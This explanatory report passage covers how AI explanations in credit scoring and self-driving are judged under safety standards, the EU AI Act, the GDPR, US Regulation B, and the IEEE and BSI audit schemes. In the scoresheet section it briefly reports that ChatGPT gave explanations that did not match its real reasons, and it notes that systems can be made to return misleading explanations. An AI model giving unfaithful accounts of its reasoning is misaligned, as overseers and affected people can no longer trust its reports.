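Priyadershi and colleagues distinguish whether a method gives the right kind of output from whether that output is good, which a catalogue can fail to do. They derived 19 criteria from four safety documents that apply to self-driving cars, then scored six types of method on each. A method type got 2 points if that kind of output could satisfy the criterion, 1 if it could partly satisfy it, and 0 if it couldn't. One criterion for identifying hazards requires a chain of causes from a condition, such as darkness, to dangerous behaviour. SHAP produces a ranked list, so even an improved version would not provide this chain.

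A *structural causal model*, which represents causes and effects as a graph with arrows, scored 8 out of 8 for identifying hazards, while the best non-causal method scored 3. But when Priyadershi and colleagues fitted such a graph to their driving data, it connected only three of the seven alterations to changes in the car's path, or four with a looser statistical setting. A simple comparison of the original and altered clips had detected all seven, but it doesn't produce a causal chain.

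The scores are debatable because the researchers did the scoring themselves and read "cause" in the safety documents in a strict sense that favours causal models, as they acknowledge. But the result for the fitted graph doesn't depend on that reading, and it supports their view that the right type of output is necessary but not sufficient.

Other guides leave the same gap. AI Standards Hub's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a guide to explainability throughout a model's life cycle, which is meant to help organisations formulate requirements but "is not a requirements specification". This restraint is reasonable because an error rate that is tolerable in film recommendations could be unacceptable in lending, but it means each organisation has to set its own threshold for what is acceptable.

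The bank can set a very high pass mark for whether the advice in the applicant's letter works. It can resubmit every refused application with the change stated in the letter, and hold back the letter if the application is still refused. The pass mark for understanding is harder to choose. If 80 out of 100 test readers know what to do next, the bank has to decide whether it can accept confusing the other 20, and it won't find the answer in a catalogue of methods.

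## What the law requires to be explained

The law sets some of the criteria for an adequate explanation that catalogues of methods leave open. ISO/IEC intend TS 6254 to help organisations comply with regulations, whatever terms those regulations use, and its distinction between local and global explanations sorts legal duties fairly well. But the laws that matter most to a refused applicant require explanations of decisions, not model predictions. These explanations must give the reasons that actually led to the decision, so a bank can give an explanation that fits TS 6254's definition and still break the law.

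The table covers three duties in the EU's AI Act, one in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and one in US credit law. The third column's entries for the AI Act follow Sovrano and colleagues, who class Article 86 as local, Article 13 as both local and global, and Article 11 as global. The fourth column is an interpretation, because none of these laws uses the terms "model-level" and "system-level".

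| Duty | Who explains to whom | Decisions covered | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | One and in general | System |
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider to authorities and assessors | In general | System, including its models |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | One | The system's role in the decision |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Data controller to the person | One | The automated procedure, which may produce only a score |
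| US Regulation B | Lender to applicant | One | Whichever part of the process led to the refusal |

### The AI Act's three duties

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A *provider* develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and a *deployer* uses it. In the loan example, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer, but a bank that builds its own software is both.

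Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A provider could argue that a score of 0.74 is enough if the instructions cover what it means, how often it is wrong and for whom. ISO/IEC would class most of that information as transparency, not explainability. The argument is weaker for a system whose users have to judge individual cases, because Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly and override it.

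Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its contents. These include the general logic of the system and its algorithms, what the system optimises for, how much the different parameters matter, and how its software components feed into each other. Annex IV also requires the "rationale" behind the main design choices, meaning the developers' reasons for building the system as they did. TS 6254 uses the word in a different sense, so a supplier who promises "rationales" should say which kind.

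Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives the applicant a right directly. If a deployer uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person thinks the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they have a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human reviewer made the final decision.

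A SHAP chart of the score would not satisfy Article 86 for the applicant refused under the residence rule. A supplier that promises "local explanations" may therefore not give the bank what it needs to comply with that article.

If the software company rents its scoring model from a credit bureau, it may not know enough to write any of this. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. It also lets small and medium-sized companies supply the Annex IV documentation on a simplified form.

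### When the duties start

The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties, including Articles 11 and 13. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment, according to National Law Review. The original date for lending was 2 August 2026. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028.

Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, and the postponement does not mention it. Formally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk does not apply until December 2027. So an applicant who receives a refusal in December 2026 probably can't rely on Article 86 yet.

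Many applicants may not be able to rely on it after that date either. If a system was already on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, a supplier can even go on selling further copies of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A bank that installs its loan software in November 2027 and never redesigns it might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Whether retraining the scoring model counts as a significant change could matter a great deal. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

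Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, which will often be the case in consumer lending. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to a clear explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of their data.

### A €10 phone contract

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. For years it was unclear how much information that meant. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

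A mobile phone operator had refused a customer (CK in the judgment) a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (D&B). CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic behind the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting".

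An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough for CK to understand how D&B had produced her score. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless decided that D&B had done its duty, although D&B had told her nothing more. CK sued again, and the second court appointed an expert to say what D&B would have to disclose. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data D&B had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
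- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that D&B had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value, such as an age band

The expert also wanted D&B to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answers. The Austrian court had reason to want this check, because the score D&B had disclosed to CK suggested that her creditworthiness was very good, which was hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10 a month.

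The CJEU held that D&B had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had *actually applied* to CK's data to reach her result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. The explanation is meant to let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

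The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, so the ruling partly supports Wachter and colleagues' argument that people don't need to see a model's internal logic. But a counterfactual probably isn't enough by itself. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) summarises the ruling as also requiring that people can understand which of their data the company used. In the case of the misread payslip, this would reveal the wrong income figure.

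The ruling doesn't forbid companies from disclosing a formula. If the bank's scoring model is a short points table, the table with the applicant's points filled in may be the clearest explanation. The court objected to complexity, and that objection would apply to the parameters of a neural network.

D&B could not refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret. A company that believes the information contains a trade secret has to submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a country can't decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

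This right has a large gap because it covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a bank can try to avoid it by adding a human reviewer. The CJEU narrowed the gap in an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held in 2023 that producing a credit score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter a contract. A credit bureau whose score largely determines a bank's decisions therefore has to explain the score, even if someone at the bank signs the decision letter. If the bank scores applicants itself and its reviewer actually reconsiders each file, the applicant may have to rely on other rights.

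### Specific reasons in US credit law

US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender must either state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the lender's minimum score isn't specific enough, and neither is citing the lender's internal policies.

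The official commentary on Regulation B is more precise than the EU texts on several points. The reasons a lender gives must describe factors it actually considered. It can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant might not see how that reason relates to creditworthiness. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

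A US lender therefore could not send two of the letters from earlier examples. The letter telling the 17-year-old about the age rule gives only a justification, but Regulation B requires a rationale. The letter telling an applicant that €3,000 less debt would have been enough is also inadequate as a statement of reasons if missed payments were a principal reason for the refusal. A US lender that wanted to emphasise what applicants can control, as ISO/IEC recommend, would also have to give the legally required reasons.

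The commentary also covers systems with several parts, so US credit law has in effect used the idea of a system-level explanation for decades. If a lender combines a scoring model with another kind of evaluation, its reasons must come from the part the applicant failed. If a fixed rule led to an automatic refusal, the lender must name the factor in that rule. One of the commentary's examples is that the applicant is a minor.

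For scoring models, the commentary suggests how to calculate the reasons. The lender can name the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for people who scored at or just above the minimum. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

The choice of comparison can change the letter. Take the applicant who scored 0.74, with five missed payments, six years of credit history and €12,000 of debt. Suppose people just above the threshold average four missed payments, six years of history and €10,000 of debt. With the coefficients of the earlier logistic regression, the applicant's shortfalls are:

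| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with people just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Debt | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Credit history | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The first column lists missed payments first, while the second lists debt first and omits credit history. Both comparisons are lawful. The first shows what is unusual about the applicant, but the second is more useful for reapplying because it shows how the applicant differs from people who were narrowly approved. The Wells Fargo procedure for refusal notices, which compares applicants with an approved customer, resembles the second.

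The reasons required by US law wouldn't reveal the misread payslip, because "income insufficient" would count as specific and accurate. The GDPR's right of access helps the applicant more here, because it covers the data itself.

### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Two recent papers assess which explanation methods would help an organisation comply with the AI Act. In one, Sovrano and colleagues reviewed 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and kept the ten that at least ten surveys cited, including SHAP, LIME, anchors, partial dependence plots and DiCE, a tool that searches for counterfactuals. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. ChatGPT proposed the first ratings, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature.

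A legal expert on the team decided which properties each article demands. For Article 86, an explanation has to name only features that influenced the output, miss none that did, stay stable when the input changes slightly, and be short. Resistance to deliberate manipulation is only partly required. Detail and full coverage of the model's reasoning aren't required at all. If $q_s$ is a method's rating for property *s* divided by 5, its score in one category is the weighted average

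$$w=\frac{\sum_s \lambda_s\, q_s}{\sum_s \lambda_s}$$

where the weight $\lambda_s$ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. The overall score is the plain average of the three categories. Methods that explain the wrong thing drop out first. Partial dependence plots can't explain one decision, so they get no score for Article 86, and LIME gets none for Article 11.

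Anchors, for example, get 1 for stability and 3 for resistance to manipulation, so their robustness score for Article 86 is (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5, or 0.33. Applying the formula to the published ratings gives these results for four of the methods:

| Article 86 | SHAP | Anchors | DiCE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Robustness | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
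| Complexity | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| **Overall** | **0.80** | **0.68** | **0.67** | **0.40** |

SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14 together (0.84) and for Article 11 with Annex IV (0.76). RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP values to extract readable rules from a model, came second in both (0.70 and 0.73). The category rankings didn't change when the researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2.

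The researchers did not vary the ratings, though, which matter more than the weights. SHAP leads on Article 86 largely because it got 5 out of 5 on both measures of faithfulness. Those ratings are generous, given how poorly SHAP did in the tests by Bilodeau and colleagues. If SHAP had got 3 on both measures, its overall score would have been 0.67, and anchors would have scored slightly higher.

The scores also cover only methods for explaining a model, so a high score for Article 86 is weak evidence that the bank's letter would comply. Sovrano and colleagues say that the scores aren't proof of compliance. They are more useful for shortlisting methods. The list of required properties, which a bank's lawyers and engineers could debate, is probably more valuable than the ranking.

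*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single system that helps hospital staff decide which patients can leave a full intensive care unit. The system predicts how much longer each patient will need to stay and how likely they are to die or be readmitted, but it doesn't recommend whom to move. The team, which included a former appeals court judge, concluded that the system would be high-risk under the Act and that its provider could assess its conformity internally.

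They interviewed clinicians, followed one on a ward round, then looked for methods that could explain individual predictions. They wanted methods that work with any neural network because they regularly retrain theirs and may change its structure. Their example is a SHAP heatmap of the five most important features over several hours. They argue that it could help with three duties: reducing the risk that clinicians rely on the system uncritically (Article 9), helping the hospital interpret the output (Article 13), and supporting human oversight (Article 14). They didn't test whether clinicians make better decisions with the heatmap, and earlier user studies give some reason to doubt that they would.

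According to Hummel and colleagues, regulation gives explainability researchers practical problems to solve, and the researchers can influence what compliance looks like in practice. In particular, they think researchers can speak for patients, because the Act mostly regulates the relationship between providers and deployers. This description of the Act largely fits the articles they analyse, but they don't discuss Article 86, which gives affected people a claim against the deployer.

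### Who supplies the details

Both papers face the objection that the Act is too abstract to test anything against. An engineer can't tell from "sufficiently transparent" or "clear and meaningful" what to measure or what result is good enough. Hummel and colleagues note that the Act sets no technical methods or thresholds. They ask, for instance, how certain the hospital system has to be about a patient's remaining stay, and how it should present that certainty to doctors, managers and patients.

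The usual reply is that this is deliberate, since EU product laws generally set broad requirements and leave the details to *harmonised standards*. A European standards body can create one only in response to a specific request from the EU, and the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal (ETSI, 2025). Once it does, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities presume its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that chooses another route must show that it complies.

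TS 6254 doesn't create a presumption of conformity. A bank's supplier can use it to organise evidence, but an authority doesn't have to accept that evidence. ETSI's specification on explicability doesn't create a presumption either, because ETSI did not write its AI documents in response to the EU's request. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for that work. ISO/IEC 12792, the transparency standard, is closer to creating one because it is also a European standard, but it would still need a reference in the Official Journal.

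The closest thing to a harmonised standard on explanations is a JTC 21 draft, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards for the Act were still to come in July 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The European Union gave their lateness as one of its main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Until they arrive, a supplier preparing for Article 13 has to work from the Act itself, guidance and voluntary documents such as TS 6254.

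Even complete standards would address only part of the objection. According to Hummel and colleagues, the standards will detail Articles 9 to 15 and 17, which set out the provider's duties. Article 86 isn't among them, so no harmonised standard will create a presumption that a refusal letter is "clear and meaningful". Courts will probably have to decide that case by case, as the CJEU did for the GDPR. CK's case went on for more than five years after the first Austrian court ruled in her favour.

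Judging by Regulation B, regulators could act faster and be more specific. Its commentary specifies which comparisons lenders can make, roughly how many reasons they should give, and which part of the system the reasons must come from, although it sets no minimum faithfulness score. A bank's engineers could turn each of these specifications into a test. The European Commission could publish similar guidance for Article 86 well before December 2027, without waiting for researchers to agree on how to measure a good explanation.

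## What auditors and assessors check

A bank can test its own refusal letters, but regulators and applicants have little reason to trust the results. Someone independent has to check them, which requires criteria and access to the system. Several published schemes now offer criteria for explanations. With most of them, an assessor can easily check that an explanation exists, but checking that it is true is much harder.

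### Evaluators, auditors, certifiers and regulators

People use "audit" loosely for several different jobs:

| Role | What they do | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Tests how the system behaves | Resubmits refused applications with the change that each letter recommends |
| Auditor | Compares the system and its records with stated criteria | Checks whether the reasons in a sample of letters match the logs |
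| Certifier | Decides whether the evidence justifies a certificate | Certifies one version of the loan software |
| Regulator | Enforces the law | Orders the bank to correct its letters |

Of these, only certifiers are missing from the ten roles that ISO/IEC describe in TS 6254.

An evaluator can do useful work without a pass mark, for example, by finding that 12 of 200 letters give a wrong reason. An auditor has to decide whether 12 is too many, and a certifier has to act on that decision. According to the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, auditors need suitable and reliable criteria, methods and tools before anyone can issue security certificates for AI.

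### Requirements and guidance

ETSI's specification on explicability is fairly easy to audit. Its "shall" clauses state what a designer has to do, and an annex provides blank templates for the documentation. The table lists some of what an auditor could check for the loan software:

| Subject | What the documents can show | What needs judgement or testing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The bank has written a statement of purpose | A layperson can interpret it in only one way |
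| Data sources | The bank has named each source and how it verifies the source's authenticity | The verification works |
| Accuracy | The bank has published a measure and a target | The software reaches the target on live applications |
| Logging | The bank has listed the events it logs | The list includes the events that matter |
| Data integrity | The bank has a way to detect changes to stored payslips | The document reader extracts the right figures from them |

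An auditor can check the middle column by reading, but the right-hand column is much harder to check. For example, ETSI wants the statement of purpose to be impossible to interpret in more than one way, which no auditor can prove. ETSI also sets no minimum accuracy, so a designer who publishes a recall target of 60% and meets it has done what the clause requires. The loan software could satisfy everything in the middle column and still read an income of €5,200 as €520.

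TS 6254 mainly offers guidance, so an auditor has little to pass or fail, and a supplier's claim to "comply with TS 6254" is almost untestable.

An auditor can still use the document if a contract turns parts of it into criteria. For example, an auditor can test the requirement "Explanations shall have a behavioural accuracy of at least 95% on refused applications", because TS 6254 defines behavioural accuracy and the contract sets the threshold. The auditor could also ask the bank to show who each explanation is for and why the bank chose that method. A bank that can't answer probably never considered the question, though a good answer wouldn't establish that the explanation itself is good.

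### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

IEEE approved standard 7001, an attempt to make transparency measurable, in December 2021 and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). The standard is available through a free-access programme and covers autonomous systems in general, including software that recommends whether to grant a loan.

The standard defines five stakeholder groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale, on which 0 means no transparency. The higher levels run from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. A system gets a separate score for each group, so it can score high for one and low for another.

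*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which Winfield's working group wrote. The paper defines transparency as the transfer of honest information relevant to the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form meaningful to the recipient. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can access, whereas TS 6254 treats the two as separate concepts. The IEEE definition is also stricter in one respect, because it requires the information to be honest. If the bank writes to a 17-year-old and falsely says that its software applied the age rule, the letter still counts as an explanation under TS 6254, but it isn't transparent under the IEEE definition.

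The table gives the draft levels for incident investigators, in the version for robots, and a possible equivalent for the loan software.

| Level | Robot | Loan software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A device records the surroundings before and during an accident and can play them back | The bank keeps everything the applicant submitted |
| 2 | A time-stamped log covers sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical actions | A time-stamped log covers the payslip file, the application and the letter |
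| 3 | The log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions | The log also shows that the software refused the loan instead of sending it to a person |
| 4 | The log includes the reasons for those decisions | The log also shows the score of 0.46, the threshold of 0.60 and the income of 520 |
| 5 | Investigators get tools for visualising the log | A screen shows each step next to the document it used |

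These levels are cumulative. With a level 3 log, someone investigating the misread payslip would know that the software had refused a person who earns €5,200 a month, but not why. The misread figure of 520 appears only at level 4. Winfield and colleagues note that level 4 requires access to a robot's internal processes, which its programming interface wouldn't normally provide.

For users, level 1 in the draft is a manual, level 2 is an interactive version of it, level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?" and level 4 is one that answers "what would you do if...?" The levels aren't cumulative, so a designer can offer the interactive version without the manual. Level 5 was undefined in the draft, but in the published standard it is a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context.

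In 2021, levels 3 and 4 were beyond the state of the art in robotics, and the working group deliberately set them high to challenge designers. Language models have since made it easy to build a system that answers both questions, but they haven't made it easy to ensure that the answers are true. This is a problem for assessors, because each level only requires them to check that a property is demonstrably present. An assessor who takes the definition of transparency seriously should also test whether the answers are honest, but the levels don't specify how.

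The minimum for compliance is very low. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so loan software that offers only a user manual would pass. Winfield and colleagues recognise this and say that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading. They say the correct description gives the system's level for each group, with the evidence for it.

The levels can also be used as a specification. In one example, an invented company designing a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals sets itself level 2 for users and the public, 3 for certifiers and investigators, and 4 for lawyers. It also explains why it doesn't aim higher. Investigators, for example, don't need level 4 or 5 because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. The same argument suggests that the loan software needs at least level 4, since its scoring model learned its criteria from data and nobody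 can look them up in a list of behaviours. Any bank would do well to record its reasons for not providing more, because an auditor can then test them.

Certification is a separate step. IEEE (2022) also has criteria for certifying the transparency of autonomous systems, with up to three levels for cases that need closer examination.

### A scoresheet for explanations

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) argues that the levels in IEEE 7001 cover explanations in little detail. It cites one of the standard's own examples, an assessment of a system that helps doctors with diagnoses. The assessment requires interactive information about how the system works and answers to "why?" and "what if?" questions, but it doesn't cover how the system produces its explanations or how anyone would know that they match its actual reasons.

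Their scoresheet is a one-page form that covers these points without using numbers. The table shows the form filled in for the bank's loan software, assuming that the bank trained the scoring model (a logistic regression) itself but bought the document reader. The bank's letters give the main reasons for a refusal and one change that would have led to approval.

| Item on the scoresheet | Loan software |
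|---|---|
| Source code and training data | Available for the scoring model, not for the document reader |
| Access to developers | Yes, except the reader's |
| Access to trusted domain experts | Yes, the bank's credit officers |
| Reliability of explanations | High for the score, threshold and rules; not applicable to the reader, which explains nothing |
| Steps taken to ensure reliability | The letter program uses the logged figures, and the bank reruns each application with the suggested change |
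| Information on *how* the system works | Yes |
| Information on *how well* it works | No, because nobody has measured the reader's errors |
| Features of local explanations | Not customised or interactive; no indication of confidence or of how far the explanation generalises |
| Concepts in the explanations | Features, such as debt |
| Questions answered | "Why?" and "How to be?" (what change would give another outcome) |
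| Who produces the explanations | The software, automatically |

A buyer can see from this sheet that the bank explains its refusals well if the reader got the figures right, and that nobody knows how often the reader gets them right. A single overall grade would hide this. Winikoff and colleagues recommend one annotated sheet for a system whose parts differ in how well they can be explained. They faced this problem with a taxi-planning system whose developers could explain the plans but not the actions of the learned component that carried them out.

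They filled in sheets for six systems. ChatGPT, which they asked for travel advice about Wellington, answered many kinds of question about its recommendations. But they found no information on steps to ensure that its answers reflected its real reasons, so they concluded that nobody could rely on those answers. When they asked why it hadn't recommended a particular café, it listed reasons to go there. By contrast, a service robot kept a log from which its developers could work out reliable answers to many questions, but only manually.

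The reliability entry matters most. An assessor can fill it in by asking the developers how the system generates explanations or by running an experiment, which doesn't require access to the model. The assessor looks for two cases with different outcomes where the explanation cites only features that the cases share. Suppose an auditor submits two applications that are identical except for the applicant's district. The software approves one and refuses the other, and the refusal letter cites the applicant's debts. Since the debts are the same in both applications, the letter has left out something that affected the decision.

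When Winikoff and colleagues published the scoresheet, only they had used it, so it isn't clear whether two assessors would fill it in the same way. "High" reliability in particular could mean almost anything without an agreed test. Winikoff and colleagues suggest that organisations could also use the form to specify what they want before they build or buy a system, such as a bank's loan software.

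### Germany's audit catalogues

BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) sets a baseline level of security that independent auditors can assess in AI cloud services. It would apply to a company that rents out a scoring model through the cloud. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* lists explainability as one of AIC4's seven areas, along with security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, and bias.

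AIC4 adds to C5, the BSI's general catalogue for cloud computing, so a company that rents out a scoring model would need to meet both the general and the AI criteria. An AIC4 audit would give the bank evidence about the rented service, but not about the bank's own threshold, policy rules or letters. The bank therefore couldn't use an AIC4 report to prove to its regulator that it explains its decisions properly.

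The catalogue is also getting old. heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reports that a new version of C5 has replaced the 2020 edition. In July 2026 the BSI published a draft of a broader framework, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, or A5. usd's *A5* (2026), a news item from a security company, says the draft is for everyone along the AI value chain, including providers and operators. Comments were open until 31 August. A5 looks like a natural successor to AIC4, but it is still a draft and may not replace it.

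For lending, BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) is probably a better starting point than either. Its criteria come with suggested methods and tools for testing the system and checking its documents. The BSI wrote it in English to help banks and insurers across the EU apply the AI Act.

### Partly and fully explainable systems

IEEE is also working on a standard, P2976, that would let a supplier label a product as explainable. According to IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), P2976 will define the mandatory and optional requirements for an AI method, algorithm, application or system to count as explainable, and will distinguish "partially explainable" from "fully or strongly explainable".

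No supplier can earn either label yet. IEEE's *Standard for XAI* (2021), the original project plan, gave July 2024 as the expected date for the working group to finish. In October 2025 an IEEE committee recommended a new title and an extension to the end of 2027 (IEEE, 2025), and IEEE approved the modified project on 4 November. The original plan also included a machine-readable format for the requirements, which the current description omits.

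Such labels would be easier for buyers to use than a scoresheet, but they might mislead them. A label, like any claim that a system is explainable, means little unless it names an audience. And because the plan covers methods and algorithms as well as whole systems, a supplier could combine a fully explainable scoring model with a document reader that nobody understands, then advertise the model's label. The working group could prevent both problems by requiring every label to state its audience and which parts of the product it covers.

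### Evidence of the wrong type

An auditor can reject some evidence without testing whether it is accurate, because even an accurate version wouldn't answer the question. This is the idea behind the rubric of Priyadershi and colleagues, the NVIDIA employees who tested explanation methods on a driving model. Their 19 criteria come from four publications:

- AMLAS, guidance from the University of York on showing that machine learning is safe
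- ISO 26262, on the functional safety of road vehicles
- ISO 21448, on whether a vehicle's intended functions are safe
- ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles

They spread the criteria over seven stages of a system's life: hazard identification, safety requirements, data management, model development, verification, runtime monitoring and incident investigation. They then rated six types of method by whether each could satisfy a criterion in principle:

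| Type of method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactuals | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| The driving model's written reasons | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| GradCAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

To compare methods at one stage, they add up each method's points (2, 1 or 0 per criterion), subtract the best non-causal total from the best causal one, and divide by the maximum. For hazard identification, the structural causal model's 8 points out of 8, against 3 for counterfactuals, give a gap of

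$$\Delta = \frac{8-3}{8} = 62.5\%$$

The gap is 50% for data management and for incident investigation. Priyadershi and colleagues consider causal methods necessary at a stage if the gap is at least 30%, which is true only of these three stages. Changing any single rating wouldn't change this result. For example, if the causal model only partly satisfied one of the hazard criteria, the gap would still be (7 − 3)/8, or 50%. A bias that affected many ratings could still change the result, and the researchers plan to have two or three outside raters repeat the scoring.

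Two surveys of explanation research for self-driving cars found no use of structural causal models at any stage. SHAP and similar methods dominate model development and verification. An auditor who accepts customary practice might therefore accept a ranked list of features where the safety publications call for a chain of causes.

The same check works for the loan software. If the criterion is "the letter names the part of the system that led to the refusal", a SHAP chart of the scoring model fails whatever its values, because it can't show the residence rule.

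Evidence can pass this check and still be wrong. The causal graph that Priyadershi and colleagues fitted to their driving clips was the right type of output for identifying hazards, but it missed four of the seven alterations that moved the car's path: fog, motion blur, rain and blocked sensors. The researchers attribute this to their statistical test. An auditor who only confirmed that the supplier provided a causal graph would have approved one that left out rain. Worse, a reader could easily take the missing arrow as evidence that rain is harmless.

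The researchers also tried to identify the responsible alteration from its later effects. They were right 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always named the most common answer (30.8%). They add that evidence of the wrong type can still help to decide where to look. When the path moved by more than a metre but the model's written reasons stayed the same, SHAP had the responsible alteration among its top five features 52.9% of the time. SHAP is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist possible causes, but it doesn't prove which one was responsible.

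### How many letters an outsider would need

Some auditors have no access to the system. A consumer group, for example, might ask thousands of applicants for their letters, then check the letters for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that this kind of audit can require an enormous number of decisions and explanations.

In this setting, each explanation is a simple rule that is supposed to hold for people similar to the applicant. A letter might say that, among people with a similar income and credit history, the bank refuses anyone who owes more than €10,000. To check this, the consumer group needs other applicants with a similar income and credit history who owe more than €10,000. If any of them got the loan, the rule is wrong.

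The difficulty is finding those people. If a rule applies to a share λ of all applicants and the group collects *n* letters, the expected number of people it can use to check that rule is

$$n \lambda$$

The group therefore needs about 1/λ letters before it can expect even one. By the theorem, the number of explanations an auditor needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people that each explanation covers.

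That share shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose a model has 17 independent features, and two applicants count as similar if they fall in the same half of applicants on each one. Even under this very loose definition, the rule applies to only one person in 2¹⁷, or 131,072. If they must fall in the same tenth on each feature, the rule applies to one person in 10¹⁷, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. Real features are correlated, so the real share would be larger, but the consumer group would usually still have too few letters.

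Günther and colleagues later showed that many SHAP explanations of an arbitrarily complex model can be as uninformative as one, which is another reason for pessimism. A system can also be made to return misleading explanations, so an auditor shouldn't conclude that a set of letters is true just because the letters are plausible and consistent.

Outside audits can still be useful despite these results. Any contradiction an auditor finds is conclusive, and a crude error, such as letters that always give debt as the reason, may show up in a few dozen cases. But outsiders usually can't establish that the letters are right. The difficulty also depends on auditors having to wait for suitable applicants, because those who can submit invented applications can create as many similar applicants as they need.

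### What access allows an auditor to check

More access makes different checks possible:

| Access | What the auditor can check | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and decisions | Whether any letters contradict each other | Whether consistent letters are true |
| Test applications | Whether a suggested change leads to approval, and whether changing only the district alters the result | Which part of the system caused a particular refusal |
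| Logs with the values passed between parts | Whether a letter names the right part and uses the right figures | Why the model gave its score |
| The models and rules in force at the time | Whether rerunning a past decision supports the letter | Why the developers chose this design |
| Developers, tests and training data | Whether the bank looked for known weaknesses | Problems that nobody has looked for |

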